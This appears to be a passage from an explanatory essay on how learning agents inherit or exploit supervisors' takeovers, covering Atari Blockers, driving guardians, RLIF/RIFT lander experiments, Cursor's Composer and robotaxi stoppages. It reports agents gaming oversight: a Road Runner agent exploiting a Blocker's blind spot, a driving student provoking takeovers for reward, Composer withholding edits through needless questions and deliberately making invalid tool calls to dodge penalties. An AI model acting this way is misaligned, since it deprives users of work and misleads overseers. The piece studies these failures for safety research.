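When the team tried the Pong Blocker on other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, the filter blocked every catastrophe.

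Road Runner was a harder test because the agent could score more by dying. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise these deaths because they looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

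The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. However, they could make this repair only because they were free to watch the bird die thousands of times first.

This part of the experiment most closely resembles a slightly wrong goal in the real world. The inherited caution worked for a long time, then failed almost completely once the agent had searched long enough to find a gap. A low threshold makes gaps rarer, but it can't prevent a death that the Blocker scores as perfectly safe.

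### The labelling bill

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time a Blocker needs:

time = seconds per frame × frames watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds to review each frame, and a new agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 frames. The Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, so collecting them took about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of human review.

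If the agent has already learned to avoid the zone somewhere else, and attempts a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, the human would have to watch for 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year. A safer agent takes longer to supervise in this way because it produces fewer catastrophes to label. They suggested seeking out catastrophes deliberately, or calling the human only when the agent gets near something dangerous or unfamiliar.

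Later systems also automate the supervisor's work. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to take over from a robot, what correction to make and when to return control. The agent keeps learning alongside the robot, and a human can still take over if needed.

### A driving student that leaned on its guardian

If a Blocker is never switched off, we can't learn how the agent behaves without it. Peng, Li and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021). Their supervisor, called the guardian, was mostly another neural network. It contained an expert driving policy and a switch. If the expert gave the student agent's proposed action a probability density of at least η, the student acted. Otherwise the expert acted, and the system recorded a takeover. The students trained on 100 road scenes, and the researchers then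 tested them without the guardian on scenes from a separate set of 50.

A student in this position has an easy way to score well. It can do something absurd, which makes the expert take over, and then collect the reward for the expert's driving. To prevent this, the training allows a limited number of takeovers per trip, *C*, and charges a price λ for each one above the limit. The objective is

expected reward − λ × (expected takeovers − *C*).

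The price rises while the student exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. In these experiments *C* was 20.

The table shows the students' results on the test scenes. Most violations are collisions, and hitting a traffic cone counts the same as hitting a car.

| Driver | Trips completed | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| Student with the full method | 85% | 0.56 |
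| Student with no price on takeovers | 0% | 1.00 |
| Student with takeovers triggered by distance | 57% | 0.91 |
| Student with takeovers as its only signal | 79% | 0.43 |
| Student that imitated recordings of the expert | 57% | 0.13 |

The student trained with no penalty for takeovers drove straight for the edge of the road, which worked in training but was useless without a supervisor to take over. An agent that collects reward while its supervisor is driving therefore needs some penalty for takeovers.

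An agent trained with such a penalty can still learn to move. The student that learned only from takeovers completed 79% of its trips, because the guardian intervened whenever the student did something the expert would be unlikely to do. That included stopping on an open road, which a supervisor who only brakes doesn't correct.

Under the distance rule, the guardian stepped in whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, much as a nervous passenger might. The student completed fewer trips and had more violations than with the full method, although violations varied a lot between runs. The researchers attributed the difference to the difficulty of writing rules that cover every danger. In this case, misplaced caution made the student less useful without making it safer.

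The imitator in the last row averaged 15 km/h, against nearly 28 km/h for the student trained with the full method, and had less than a quarter of the violations. Over 100 trips, the faster student would complete 28 more and cause 43 more violations. It is the better choice only if a completed trip is worth more than about one and a half violations, which is plausible if most violations involve cones but not if they involve people. The imitator didn't inherit its slowness, however. It learned from recordings, not takeovers, and the expert in those recordings drove at about the same speed as the faster student, so imitation training somehow made the imitator slower than the expert it learned from.

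### A stricter guardian

The threshold η sets how strict the guardian is. Peng and colleagues prove that the expected number of unsafe steps during training, with later steps discounted by γ, is at most

ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γ*K*/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the expert's own chance of an unsafe action at each step and *K* measures how large a set of actions the guardian lets through. Suppose ε is 1 in a million and γ is 0.99. A tolerant guardian with η = 0.05 and *K* = 1 gives a limit of about 0.012. A stricter one with η = 0.5 and *K* = 0.5 gives about 0.005. Strictness more than halves the guaranteed risk.

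In the experiments, the student's performance fell steadily as η rose above 0.05, because a strict guardian leaves the student little room to try things. Raising η therefore made training safer but reduced what the student could do afterwards. The theorem covers only the period when the guardian is supervising, so it does not guarantee that a strictly guarded student will be safer once it drives alone.

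The team also ran a small trial in which a person with a steering wheel supervised the student on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the student completed 90% of its test trips. A student trained with a safety-oriented method but no supervisor needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%. The supervised student caused about 6 violations during training and the unsupervised one about 450. Much of that difference comes from the shorter training, but supervision also cut the rate to about a sixth, from 2.4 violations per 1,000 steps to 0.4. In the final test, the unsupervised student had fewer violations per trip, 0.06 against 0.12, but with one supervisor and one map this could easily be chance.

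The trial is good evidence that takeovers prevent harm while the supervisor is present, but it provides no evidence that the student remained the more careful driver afterwards.

### The teacher who wouldn't overtake

A teacher that takes over whenever the student does something unusual will also stop good ideas. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. Each time the student pulls out to overtake, the teacher, whose policy is to follow, takes over and steers back into line. The student never completes the manoeuvre, so it never collects evidence that overtaking works.

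They prove a limit on how well student and teacher can do together when takeovers depend on differences between their actions. The pair's total reward is at most the teacher's own total plus

√2 × (1 − β) × *R* × √(*H* − ε) / (1 − γ)².

Here β is the share of the disagreement that falls where the teacher is in control, *R* is the highest reward per step, *H* measures how varied the teacher's driving is, and ε is the takeover threshold. The limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and *R* = 1, no driver can total more than 100. If the square root is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the limit on how far the pair can beat the teacher is 141 points, so it rules nothing out. The overtaking example and the experiments are better reasons to believe in a cap.

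The alternative is a teacher that judges by expected results, much like the supervisor in the RLIF model. It takes over only if letting the student take the next action, with the teacher driving afterwards, would lower the expected total reward by more than ε, which here is a margin measured in reward. If overtaking would leave the car in a good position, the teacher lets the student overtake.

With this rule, the pair's total reward is at least the teacher's minus (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ), and the theorem sets no upper limit on that reward. If ε is 0.05, γ is 0.99 and β is 0.05, the pair earns at most 4.75 points less than the teacher would driving alone.

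To test the rule, Xue and colleagues saved a driving policy at three stages in training and used the versions as a good, a middling and a poor teacher. Ten networks estimated the value of each action, and the teacher also took over if their estimates disagreed too much, which suggested an unfamiliar situation. Students lost reward for the step before each takeover. Xue and colleagues used 100 training scenes and 50 test scenes, as in the guardian experiments.

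Students under the new rule reached about the same level within 200,000 steps whichever teacher they had. Under the older guardian method, students of the middling and poor teachers did much worse and had more violations during training. Takeovers dropped quickly under the new rule but stayed frequent under the older method. The older method did better on a simple pendulum task, where the teacher's action was probably close to the best one, but did poorly on the hopper and walker.

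These teachers were unskilled, which is different from being overcautious. The overtaking case appears in the results only as an example of what the cars did. The same rule would probably help with a competent but timid teacher, though Xue and colleagues didn't test one separately.

Lifting the cap also changes the safety guarantee. If the reward counts each violation as a loss of η points (this η is a price, unlike the guardian's threshold), the pair can have more violations than the teacher by up to

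(1 − β)ε/(η(1 − γ)) + (extra reward earned)/η.

With η = 10 and the same numbers as before, if a student helps earn 20 more points than the teacher, it could cause up to 2.5 extra violations. The teacher accepts more harm as long as the extra reward makes up for it under the designers' weighting.

Caution makes sense for the delivery robot if the harm it prevents justifies the delays it causes. A supervisor who judges by expected reward will let the robot pass a parked van when waiting would only waste time, but will also let it park on the dropped kerb, because the reward doesn't account for wheelchairs. A supervisor who stops anything unusual might have prevented that, even without knowing that the robot would block wheelchair users.

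### Which tax does the robot pay?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, distinguishes three kinds of "alignment tax" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the system can do compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the money and labour that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the product is ready. Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier made a parallel division into performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020).

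Inherited caution is a performance tax. It slows the delivery robot on every trip for as long as the habit lasts. Leike proposes measuring such taxes by how much extra computation a model needs to regain its old performance. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For robots, the equivalent measure is how many more of them are needed to do the same work. If a delivery takes 30 minutes and inherited waiting adds 3, the company needs 10% more robots to deliver parcels at the same rate.

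The 110 days of labelling belong to the other two taxes, because a company pays for supervisors' time however nervous they are and however cautious the robot becomes. Only the extra time that nervous supervisors spend on needless takeovers counts against caution. In the small driving trial, the supervised agent needed less than a tenth as many steps as the unsupervised one, so supervision might even shorten development.

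Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax may be too high, because customers can switch. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safety limits that blocked some legitimate uses. Rival products with fewer limits became more widely used, though he notes that they differed in other ways too. A tax can also be negative, as when most of OpenAI's customers preferred models trained to follow instructions over similar-sized models without that training. Inherited caution is unlikely to attract customers in the same way, because they notice when a parcel arrives later but not when a collision is avoided.

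### A break-even sum for a fleet

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 100,000 crossings a month, and its inherited habit of waiting adds 10,000 stops compared with a less cautious version of the same robot. If a stop counts as 1 lost minute and a collision as 1,000, as before, the habit must prevent at least 10 collisions a month to make up for the delay.

The company tries the bolder version for a month and counts 4 collisions. Even if caution would have prevented all of them, it would have saved only 4,000 minutes and lost 10,000. The company can reach this answer without deciding which stops were needless, because caution can't prevent more harm than the bolder robot causes.

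The number of collisions in the trial depends on whether someone was supervising the robots. If a supervisor prevented nine out of ten collisions, the bolder robot would have had 40 without supervision. A cautious habit that prevented half of those would save 20,000 minutes and be worth keeping. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* makes the related point that a car can drive smoothly and confidently more easily when a human is ready to step in. Trials with a safety driver can therefore make caution look more wasteful than it will be after the driver leaves.

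The trial month may also have been an easy one. If an ordinary month without supervision has only 4 collisions, and the habit prevents half of them, it loses 8,000 minutes a month overall. But suppose the sensors have an undiscovered fault that would cause 400 collisions in a month of heavy fog. If the habit prevents half of these too, it gains 190,000 minutes overall in that month. On average, the habit breaks even if about 4% of months are like this, or roughly one month every two years.

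The habit is very poor insurance if it makes the robot stop in the wrong places, even if the number of stops stays the same. If the habit concerns vans and the fault concerns cyclists, for example, it might prevent only 5% of collisions in either kind of month. It would then gain 10,000 minutes in a foggy month and lose 9,800 in an ordinary one, so about half of all months would have to be foggy for it to break even.

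None of the experiments measured the two numbers that matter most in this calculation: how often such faults occur and what share of the resulting harm inherited caution prevents. The Atari work comes closest to measuring the second. Inherited caution prevented all of the harm in two games. In Road Runner, it prevented 98% with the corrected Blocker, but almost none with the earlier version once the agent had found the gap in it.

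### When stopping causes the harm

So far a stop has cost only time. But a robot that stops halfway across a road can cause a collision, and so can a car that brakes for nothing. Call the chance that a stop causes a collision *s*. The earlier rule for when to stop then becomes

*p* > *c*/*H* + *s*.

If *s* is 1 in 1,000, the delivery robot's threshold doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. For someone who cares only about collisions, *c*, the cost of the delay, is zero, but the threshold is still 1 in 1,000. Stopping when the risk is below that level causes more collisions than it prevents. For the fleet above, 10,000 extra stops a month would cause 10 collisions.

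Sudden stops by self-driving cars have injured people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation that used US workplace-safety data on test drivers for Waymo and Zoox. The cars caused dozens of injuries to these drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. Hard braking was the most common cause, often for debris that wasn't there. The data are incomplete and don't show how many collisions hard braking prevented. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, also found that self-driving cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside. The injuries show that needless stops can be dangerous, but they don't show that anyone taught the cars to make them, because braking for imaginary debris is a perception error.

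Stops can also cause more disruption when many cars in a fleet make them at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that a choice is safe. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

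Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 30. If a power cut doubles the requests to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. With a delay of 15 minutes instead of 1, the delivery robot's threshold for stopping would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 67, but a robot with a fixed habit would keep stopping at 1 in 1,000. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

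Waymo wrote that it had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively. Waymo's engineers designed this caution rather than having the cars learn it from takeovers, but inherited caution could fail in the same way, because robots with the same training would all hesitate at the same moment.

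### Supervisors who stop looking

A cautious agent that keeps asking for help can also wear out the person it asks. Suppose one robot asks for help at 100 crossings a day, including 90% of the dangerous ones, and its supervisor looks properly 95% of the time. Together they catch 85.5% of the dangerous crossings. A more cautious robot asks at 1,000 crossings a day, including 99% of the dangerous ones. If its supervisor gets bored and looks properly only 80% of the time, they catch about 79%. The more cautious robot is safer only if its supervisor looks properly more than about 86% of the time.

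Designers would have to measure how far attention really falls. The responders in San Francisco had too many requests, which is different from ignoring them. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand, but that may reflect justified trust as well as boredom. Still, the calculation is a reason not to set every threshold as low as possible when a person has to answer the alarms. The Atari Blocker avoided this problem because a program's attention doesn't decline after repeated false alarms.

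### What happened when Waymo's cars became bolder

Waymo has also made its cars' ordinary driving less timid. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars used to let everyone else go first at a four-way stop. One regular passenger sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that it had to do this to expand in San Francisco because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

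The case is fairly strong evidence that caution has drawbacks in traffic, because a company with strong reasons to avoid accidents decided that its cars were too passive. It doesn't show how cars become cautious, because Ludwick did not say that the earlier politeness came from safety drivers' takeovers, and it may have come from rules that engineers wrote.

It is much harder to tell whether the change made the cars more dangerous. Bindley describes an illegal U-turn, lane changes without a signal and a pedestrian startled by a car that accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. The best independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. According to Jacobs's summary, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But those figures cover 2021 to 2024, before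 the reports of assertive driving, and Waymo's cars mostly used slower city streets. The figures show that the more timid cars were safe, but not how much their timidity contributed.

In late 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and in 2026 it reported 94% fewer. If bolder driving had caused many more serious crashes, that reduction should have shrunk, although new cities and different roads could hide a moderate effect.

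In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes the incidents to situations the software doesn't know how to interpret, and does not connect them with the assertive update. A human driver who had never seen such a roadblock would probably have slowed down and stayed behind the police car, as Hogan did the first time he saw one.

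## Does avoiding takeovers mean avoiding harm?

A car that lost a point whenever its supervisor took over at a rolling roadblock might learn to slow down and stay behind the police car, as Hogan did. It might also learn to leave the freeway at the next exit, or park on the hard shoulder until the police had gone. The supervisor probably wouldn't take over in any of these cases, so the penalty alone gives the car no reason to prefer one.

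Even a supervisor who watches everything only tells the agent what not to do. The agent can usually avoid a takeover in many ways, some useless and a few dangerous, so better cameras wouldn't solve this problem.

### Many policies with equally few takeovers

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, work out how much the instruction "do not get stopped" leaves unspecified. They study emergency stops, in which the supervisor presses a button to end the run but doesn't show the robot what it should have done instead.

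They describe each policy by its pattern of visits, which lists the share of time the robot spends taking each action in each state. Later steps count for slightly less in these shares.

Multiplying each share in the list by the chance that the supervisor stops the robot at that point, then adding up the results, gives the takeover rate. Using the true reward instead of that chance gives the average reward.

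Suppose a delivery robot has three options. It can carry a parcel over the zebra crossing, which earns 10 points, cut through the traffic, which loses 50, or leave the parcel at the depot, which earns 0. It can also mix these, for example by staying at the depot one day in four. If the supervisor takes over only when the robot cuts through traffic, a robot that minimises takeovers will avoid the traffic, but it can divide its time between the crossing and the depot in any way. Its average reward can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10.

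With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The takeover rate is still a weighted sum, so the patterns with the lowest rate form one face of the solid, which can be a flat side, an edge or a single corner. If the true reward hardly varies across that face, avoiding takeovers is nearly the same as doing the task well, but if it varies a lot, the takeovers leave most of the task unspecified.

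Suppose the robot passes ten junctions. At each one, it can cross or use a footbridge, and one choice is better. It can make the trip in 1,024 ways. At one extreme, a supervisor stops every non-optimal action, which leaves only the best trip. At the other, a supervisor stops a single bad action, such as crossing at the third junction, which leaves 512 trips, including one with the wrong choice at all nine other junctions.

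Small variation helps only if the face contains good behaviour. A supervisor who stops the robot whenever it leaves the depot also reduces the face to one corner, but the reward there is 0. The geometric account rules this out by assuming that the supervisor would never stop an expert, but overcautious supervisors stop things that an expert would do.

### The lander that stayed in the air

Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF, which penalises only takeovers, on a simulated spacecraft. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land gently on a pad. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, with smaller rewards for approaching the pad, slowing down and staying upright. A flight counts as a success at 200 points, but agents trained by RLIF don't receive this score.

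The researchers plotted flights by an optimal policy and picked out regions those flights never entered. They then wrote simple rules for an artificial supervisor, including one that stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF agents learned to avoid takeovers under this rule, but did so by staying away from the ground. Their behaviour also varied a lot from run to run, as one would expect if training could end up anywhere on a large face.

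In other tests, the artificial supervisor followed a rule like the one in the RLIF model. It stopped the craft if the craft's action was worse than the best one by more than a margin *B*, set to 5, 3 or 1. RLIF did well only with the strictest supervisor, which used a margin of 1.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a good landing from the craft's present position is worth 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the landing by one step takes away about 1 point, and firing the main engine to hover takes away another 0.3. The supervisor with *B* = 1 would object to losing 1.3 points, but the other two would let the craft hover forever, because each step on its own is only a small mistake.

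Human supervisors may do better here. In the Q-OIL experiment, people tended to step in after a robot had stopped making progress, even when its latest action looked no worse than usual. A supervisor who behaved this way would eventually stop a hovering craft, though a safety driver told to prevent accidents might not.

### Using what the robot already knew

RIFT, short for Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, adds a second source of information. The robot usually has a prior policy from imitation, simulation or hand-written rules, and that policy contains some knowledge of the task. The algorithm keeps RLIF's penalty for takeovers and looks for the policy π that maximises the expected total of

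−φ(*s*, *a*) − ω × KL(π(*s*) ‖ π₀(*s*)),

discounted over time. Here φ(*s*, *a*) is the chance of a takeover when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and π₀ is the prior policy. KL is the same measure of distance that developers use to keep language models near their starting point. The designers choose ω, which sets how strongly the prior policy counts. With ω = 0, the objective is the same as RLIF's.

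For a single decision, the solution multiplies each action's old probability by e^(−φ/ω) and rescales. Suppose that under the prior policy a craft lands gently 50% of the time, lands too fast 49% of the time and hovers 1% of the time, and that the supervisor always stops fast landings. With ω = 0.1, fast landings become about 22,000 times less likely before rescaling. The craft then lands gently about 98% of the time and hovers about 2%. Gentle landings are still 50 times as common as hovering, much as they would be if the robot discarded the behaviour its supervisors would stop. Under RLIF, a craft that always hovered would score just as well.

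In their experiments, Pronovost and colleagues replaced the prior policy's exact probabilities with a bell curve around its usual action. The distance term then becomes 0.2 times the squared change in the engine settings, which run from −1 to 1. If hovering requires changing one setting by 0.5 at every step, the penalty is 0.05 per step, or a discounted total of about 5 if the craft hovers forever. The penalty for an immediate takeover is only 1. The craft therefore has an incentive to come down, even though the supervisor would never object to its staying up.

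The prior policies were trained to imitate recordings of the optimal policy, and one of them succeeded about half the time. RLIF agents started from the same prior policy but lost its skills. RIFT achieved higher success rates at all three values of *B*, and its lead was greatest when the takeovers were least informative. In another task, a simulated runner trained by RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while the one trained by RIFT ran faster.

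RIFT still requires someone to choose ω. The best value was larger when takeovers were less informative, but values within about a factor of ten of the best worked nearly as well.

### Late, missing and false takeovers

Real supervisors react late, miss things and stop the robot for no reason. Pronovost and colleagues added these faults separately to the lander's artificial supervisor. The table shows how often the agents then landed successfully without supervision.

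| Supervisor's takeovers | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 99% of those due are missing | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 80% of flights | 47% | 92% |
| False alarm in 99% of flights | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF figures are uncertain, several by ±20 percentage points or more, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. But the difference between RLIF and RIFT is clear in every row except the last.

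Missed takeovers mainly weaken the penalty for bad actions. If the supervisor misses 99% of necessary takeovers, the average penalty drops from 1 to 0.01, but it still applies to the right actions. False alarms instead end flights early, and if nearly every flight ends early, the training data contain very few landings.

These false alarms came at random, which makes them a poor model of a nervous supervisor. If a false alarm is equally likely at every step, the alarms don't make one action look worse than another. A supervisor who is nervous about vans raises false alarms mostly near vans, so the robot learns to avoid vans.

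Another experiment came closer to this. Pronovost and colleagues changed the limit on descent speed so that it partly or fully overlapped with speeds the expert itself used, which meant the supervisor was now stopping good flying. RLIF agents again avoided the ground. RIFT agents approached the pad more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and if the first attempt failed, they sometimes circled back to try again. They had inherited the supervisor's excessive caution, but they could still land. This is encouraging for the safety-feature view, although a slow approach had little downside because the simulation gave the agents unlimited fuel.

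Other rules concerned only the craft's horizontal movement. RIFT agents that failed under those rules avoided takeovers but destroyed the craft by crashing it into the ground, which the rules did not cover.

### What the takeovers and the prior policy must contain

Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the supervisor would stop the robot more often than they would stop the expert, a small step of training makes the robot's choices match the expert's more closely in situations the expert gets into.

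A nervous supervisor can still meet this condition, for example by stopping the robot in 20% of situations when they would stop an expert in 15%. Many of their takeovers are false alarms, but avoiding takeovers still moves the robot in the right direction at first. A supervisor who stops anything that leaves the depot fails the condition. If the robot leaves on 80% of days and an expert would leave every day, this supervisor would stop the expert more often, and training would move the robot further from good behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover large steps, so even the milder supervisor's caution could eventually take the robot too far.

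The prior policy also has to contain information that the takeovers don't provide. In one test, the researchers trained a prior policy from scratch on the takeover penalty alone. It succeeded in about half of its flights, roughly as often as the prior policy trained by imitation, but using it gave RIFT no meaningful advantage over RLIF. It had learned from the same takeovers, so it couldn't add information that they lacked. A random prior policy was worse than none. When the researchers raised ω to 100, the agent stayed close to its prior policy and didn't improve.

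They also found that agents can become too cautious because of how the training data treat the end of a run. An emergency stop ends the run, so the researchers tried assigning no value to anything after it. Even with the takeover penalty set to zero, the agents learned to avoid takeovers, because a takeover meant losing all the value they would otherwise have expected from the rest of the flight. Their success rate collapsed. RIFT avoids this by counting the estimated value of continuing from where the run stopped.

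No people took part in these experiments. The supervisor was either an optimal policy trained on the true score or a set of rules the researchers derived from that policy's flights. Human takeovers might carry more information than a fixed threshold, but they might also repeat the same biases.

### A coding agent that asked instead of editing

Something similar happened at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how real users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the new version passes, Cursor can release it about five hours after the cycle began.

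Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It could lose reward for bad edits but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of those questions were presumably useful, since Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to hold back never reversed, and editing rates fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise editing rates.

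Cursor doesn't explain the quirk, but a reward with only penalties would have this effect, as with the robot that can score 0 by never leaving the kerb. If a bad edit scores −1 and everything else scores 0, even an edit with a 99% chance of being good scores worse on average than asking a question.

Composer also learned a simpler way to avoid penalties. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. The model wouldn't have needed a plan to do this, because training that makes penalised attempts less likely can make invalid calls more likely if they are never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by including examples with invalid calls as negative examples.

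Unlike in the lander case, Cursor's signal was the user's response in general, including whether edits stayed in the code and whether users sent dissatisfied follow-ups. Takeovers were at most part of it. The account is the company's own, and it doesn't say how many of the questions were unnecessary. The case is still good evidence that an agent can learn to withdraw from risky work when withdrawing carries no penalty, because Cursor had to change its reward to stop this behavior.

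Some common measures of quality would not have shown the problem. Suppose an agent gets 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones, and users keep 95% of its easy edits and 50% of its risky ones. They keep 77 edits out of 100. If the agent instead responds to every risky request with a question and never makes the edit, users keep 57 edits out of 60. The share they keep rises from 77% to 95%, although the agent does about a quarter less useful work. Cursor could see the fall in editing because it tracked the editing rate separately.

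### Holding back for the right reasons

Another Cursor product shows that holding back can be useful. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit while they type, and too many bad suggestions are distracting. In a simplified version of its reward, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, use to explain the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

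0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model should therefore show a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Unlike Composer's incentive to ask questions, this incentive to hold back ends at a point the designers chose. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on a suggestion's size.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate and the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected.

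That doesn't make Tab safer in every respect. A user may accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw, and the model still receives a reward of 0.75. The model learns to hold back when users are likely to object, but their objections are a good proxy for harm only when they can recognise the harm as they type.

### When is doing nothing safe?

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a formal condition under which blocking an agent's action is always a safe default. It treats a safety rule as a set of forbidden sequences of outward actions. For example, a rule might forbid sending an email outside the company after opening a confidential file. If a monitor blocks the email, the sequence stays as it was, so it can't become a forbidden one. Blocking is safe under any rule of this kind, as long as the agent has done nothing forbidden so far.

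The result doesn't account for delay, and it covers only the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent has shut down an old database and is about to start its replacement. If a monitor blocks the last step, the agent performs no forbidden action, but a hospital that relies on the database is left without a working one. The formal condition still holds because it doesn't cover harm from leaving a job unfinished.

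Research on impact regularisers, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, has faced the same issue. Many of these methods compare the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is often safe for a cleaning robot but would probably cause a crash for an agent driving on a motorway. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. Experts could design a safe fallback for each task, but this takes time and isn't always possible.

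When Composer puts off an edit, the code usually stays as it was, and the user can still write the change themselves. As with manual approval in Claude Code, a question is worth asking when the risk of a bad edit is high enough to justify the user's time. If the user is away, asking also stops the task until they return. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between exchanges with the user, so needless questions could cause much longer delays. Holding back could also do more harm than a clumsy repair if attackers are already using a security hole that the edit would have closed.

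The simulated lander can hover indefinitely because, as the Farama Foundation notes, its fuel is infinite. Using the engines only lowers its score. A real craft with 60 seconds of fuel that needed 20 to land could hover safely for 40 seconds. After that, it could not land safely, whatever the supervisor did.

A penalty for takeovers would give the agent an incentive to use up this reserve. Suppose any attempt to land carries the same small chance of a takeover, however long the craft waits first. With a discount factor of 0.99, postponing the attempt by 100 steps reduces the expected penalty by about 63%, so the agent scores best by waiting until it has just enough fuel to land. It would look very careful until then, but any gust of wind during the descent could make it crash.

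Waiting can also be dangerous in traffic. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. GDN Online reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and that nobody was hurt, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. Videos showed other vehicles running into the back of some of the stopped cars, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). These cars hadn't learned to stop from nervous supervisors, but a car that had could leave its passengers in the same position whenever it was in doubt.

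A stopped car can endanger people who are nowhere near it. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, called on developers to deal with a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Its letter to the industry, quoted in Carrier Management (2026), describes cars that "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of robotaxis freezing at once during an earthquake, flood or fire. A supervisor who judges a car only by whether it hits something would not take over when it blocks an ambulance, so the car would receive no penalty.

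Withdrawing safely from traffic takes some skill. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. To pull over, a car has to find a suitable space, change lanes and park. If supervisors have only taught it to brake, it may have no safe way to leave traffic.

### Telling caution from inability

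An agent that rarely does harm may be choosing safely or achieving very little. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, separates the two by marking which actions are safe and which are unsafe at each decision. If the agent's action matches neither, the benchmark records a failure to do anything useful.

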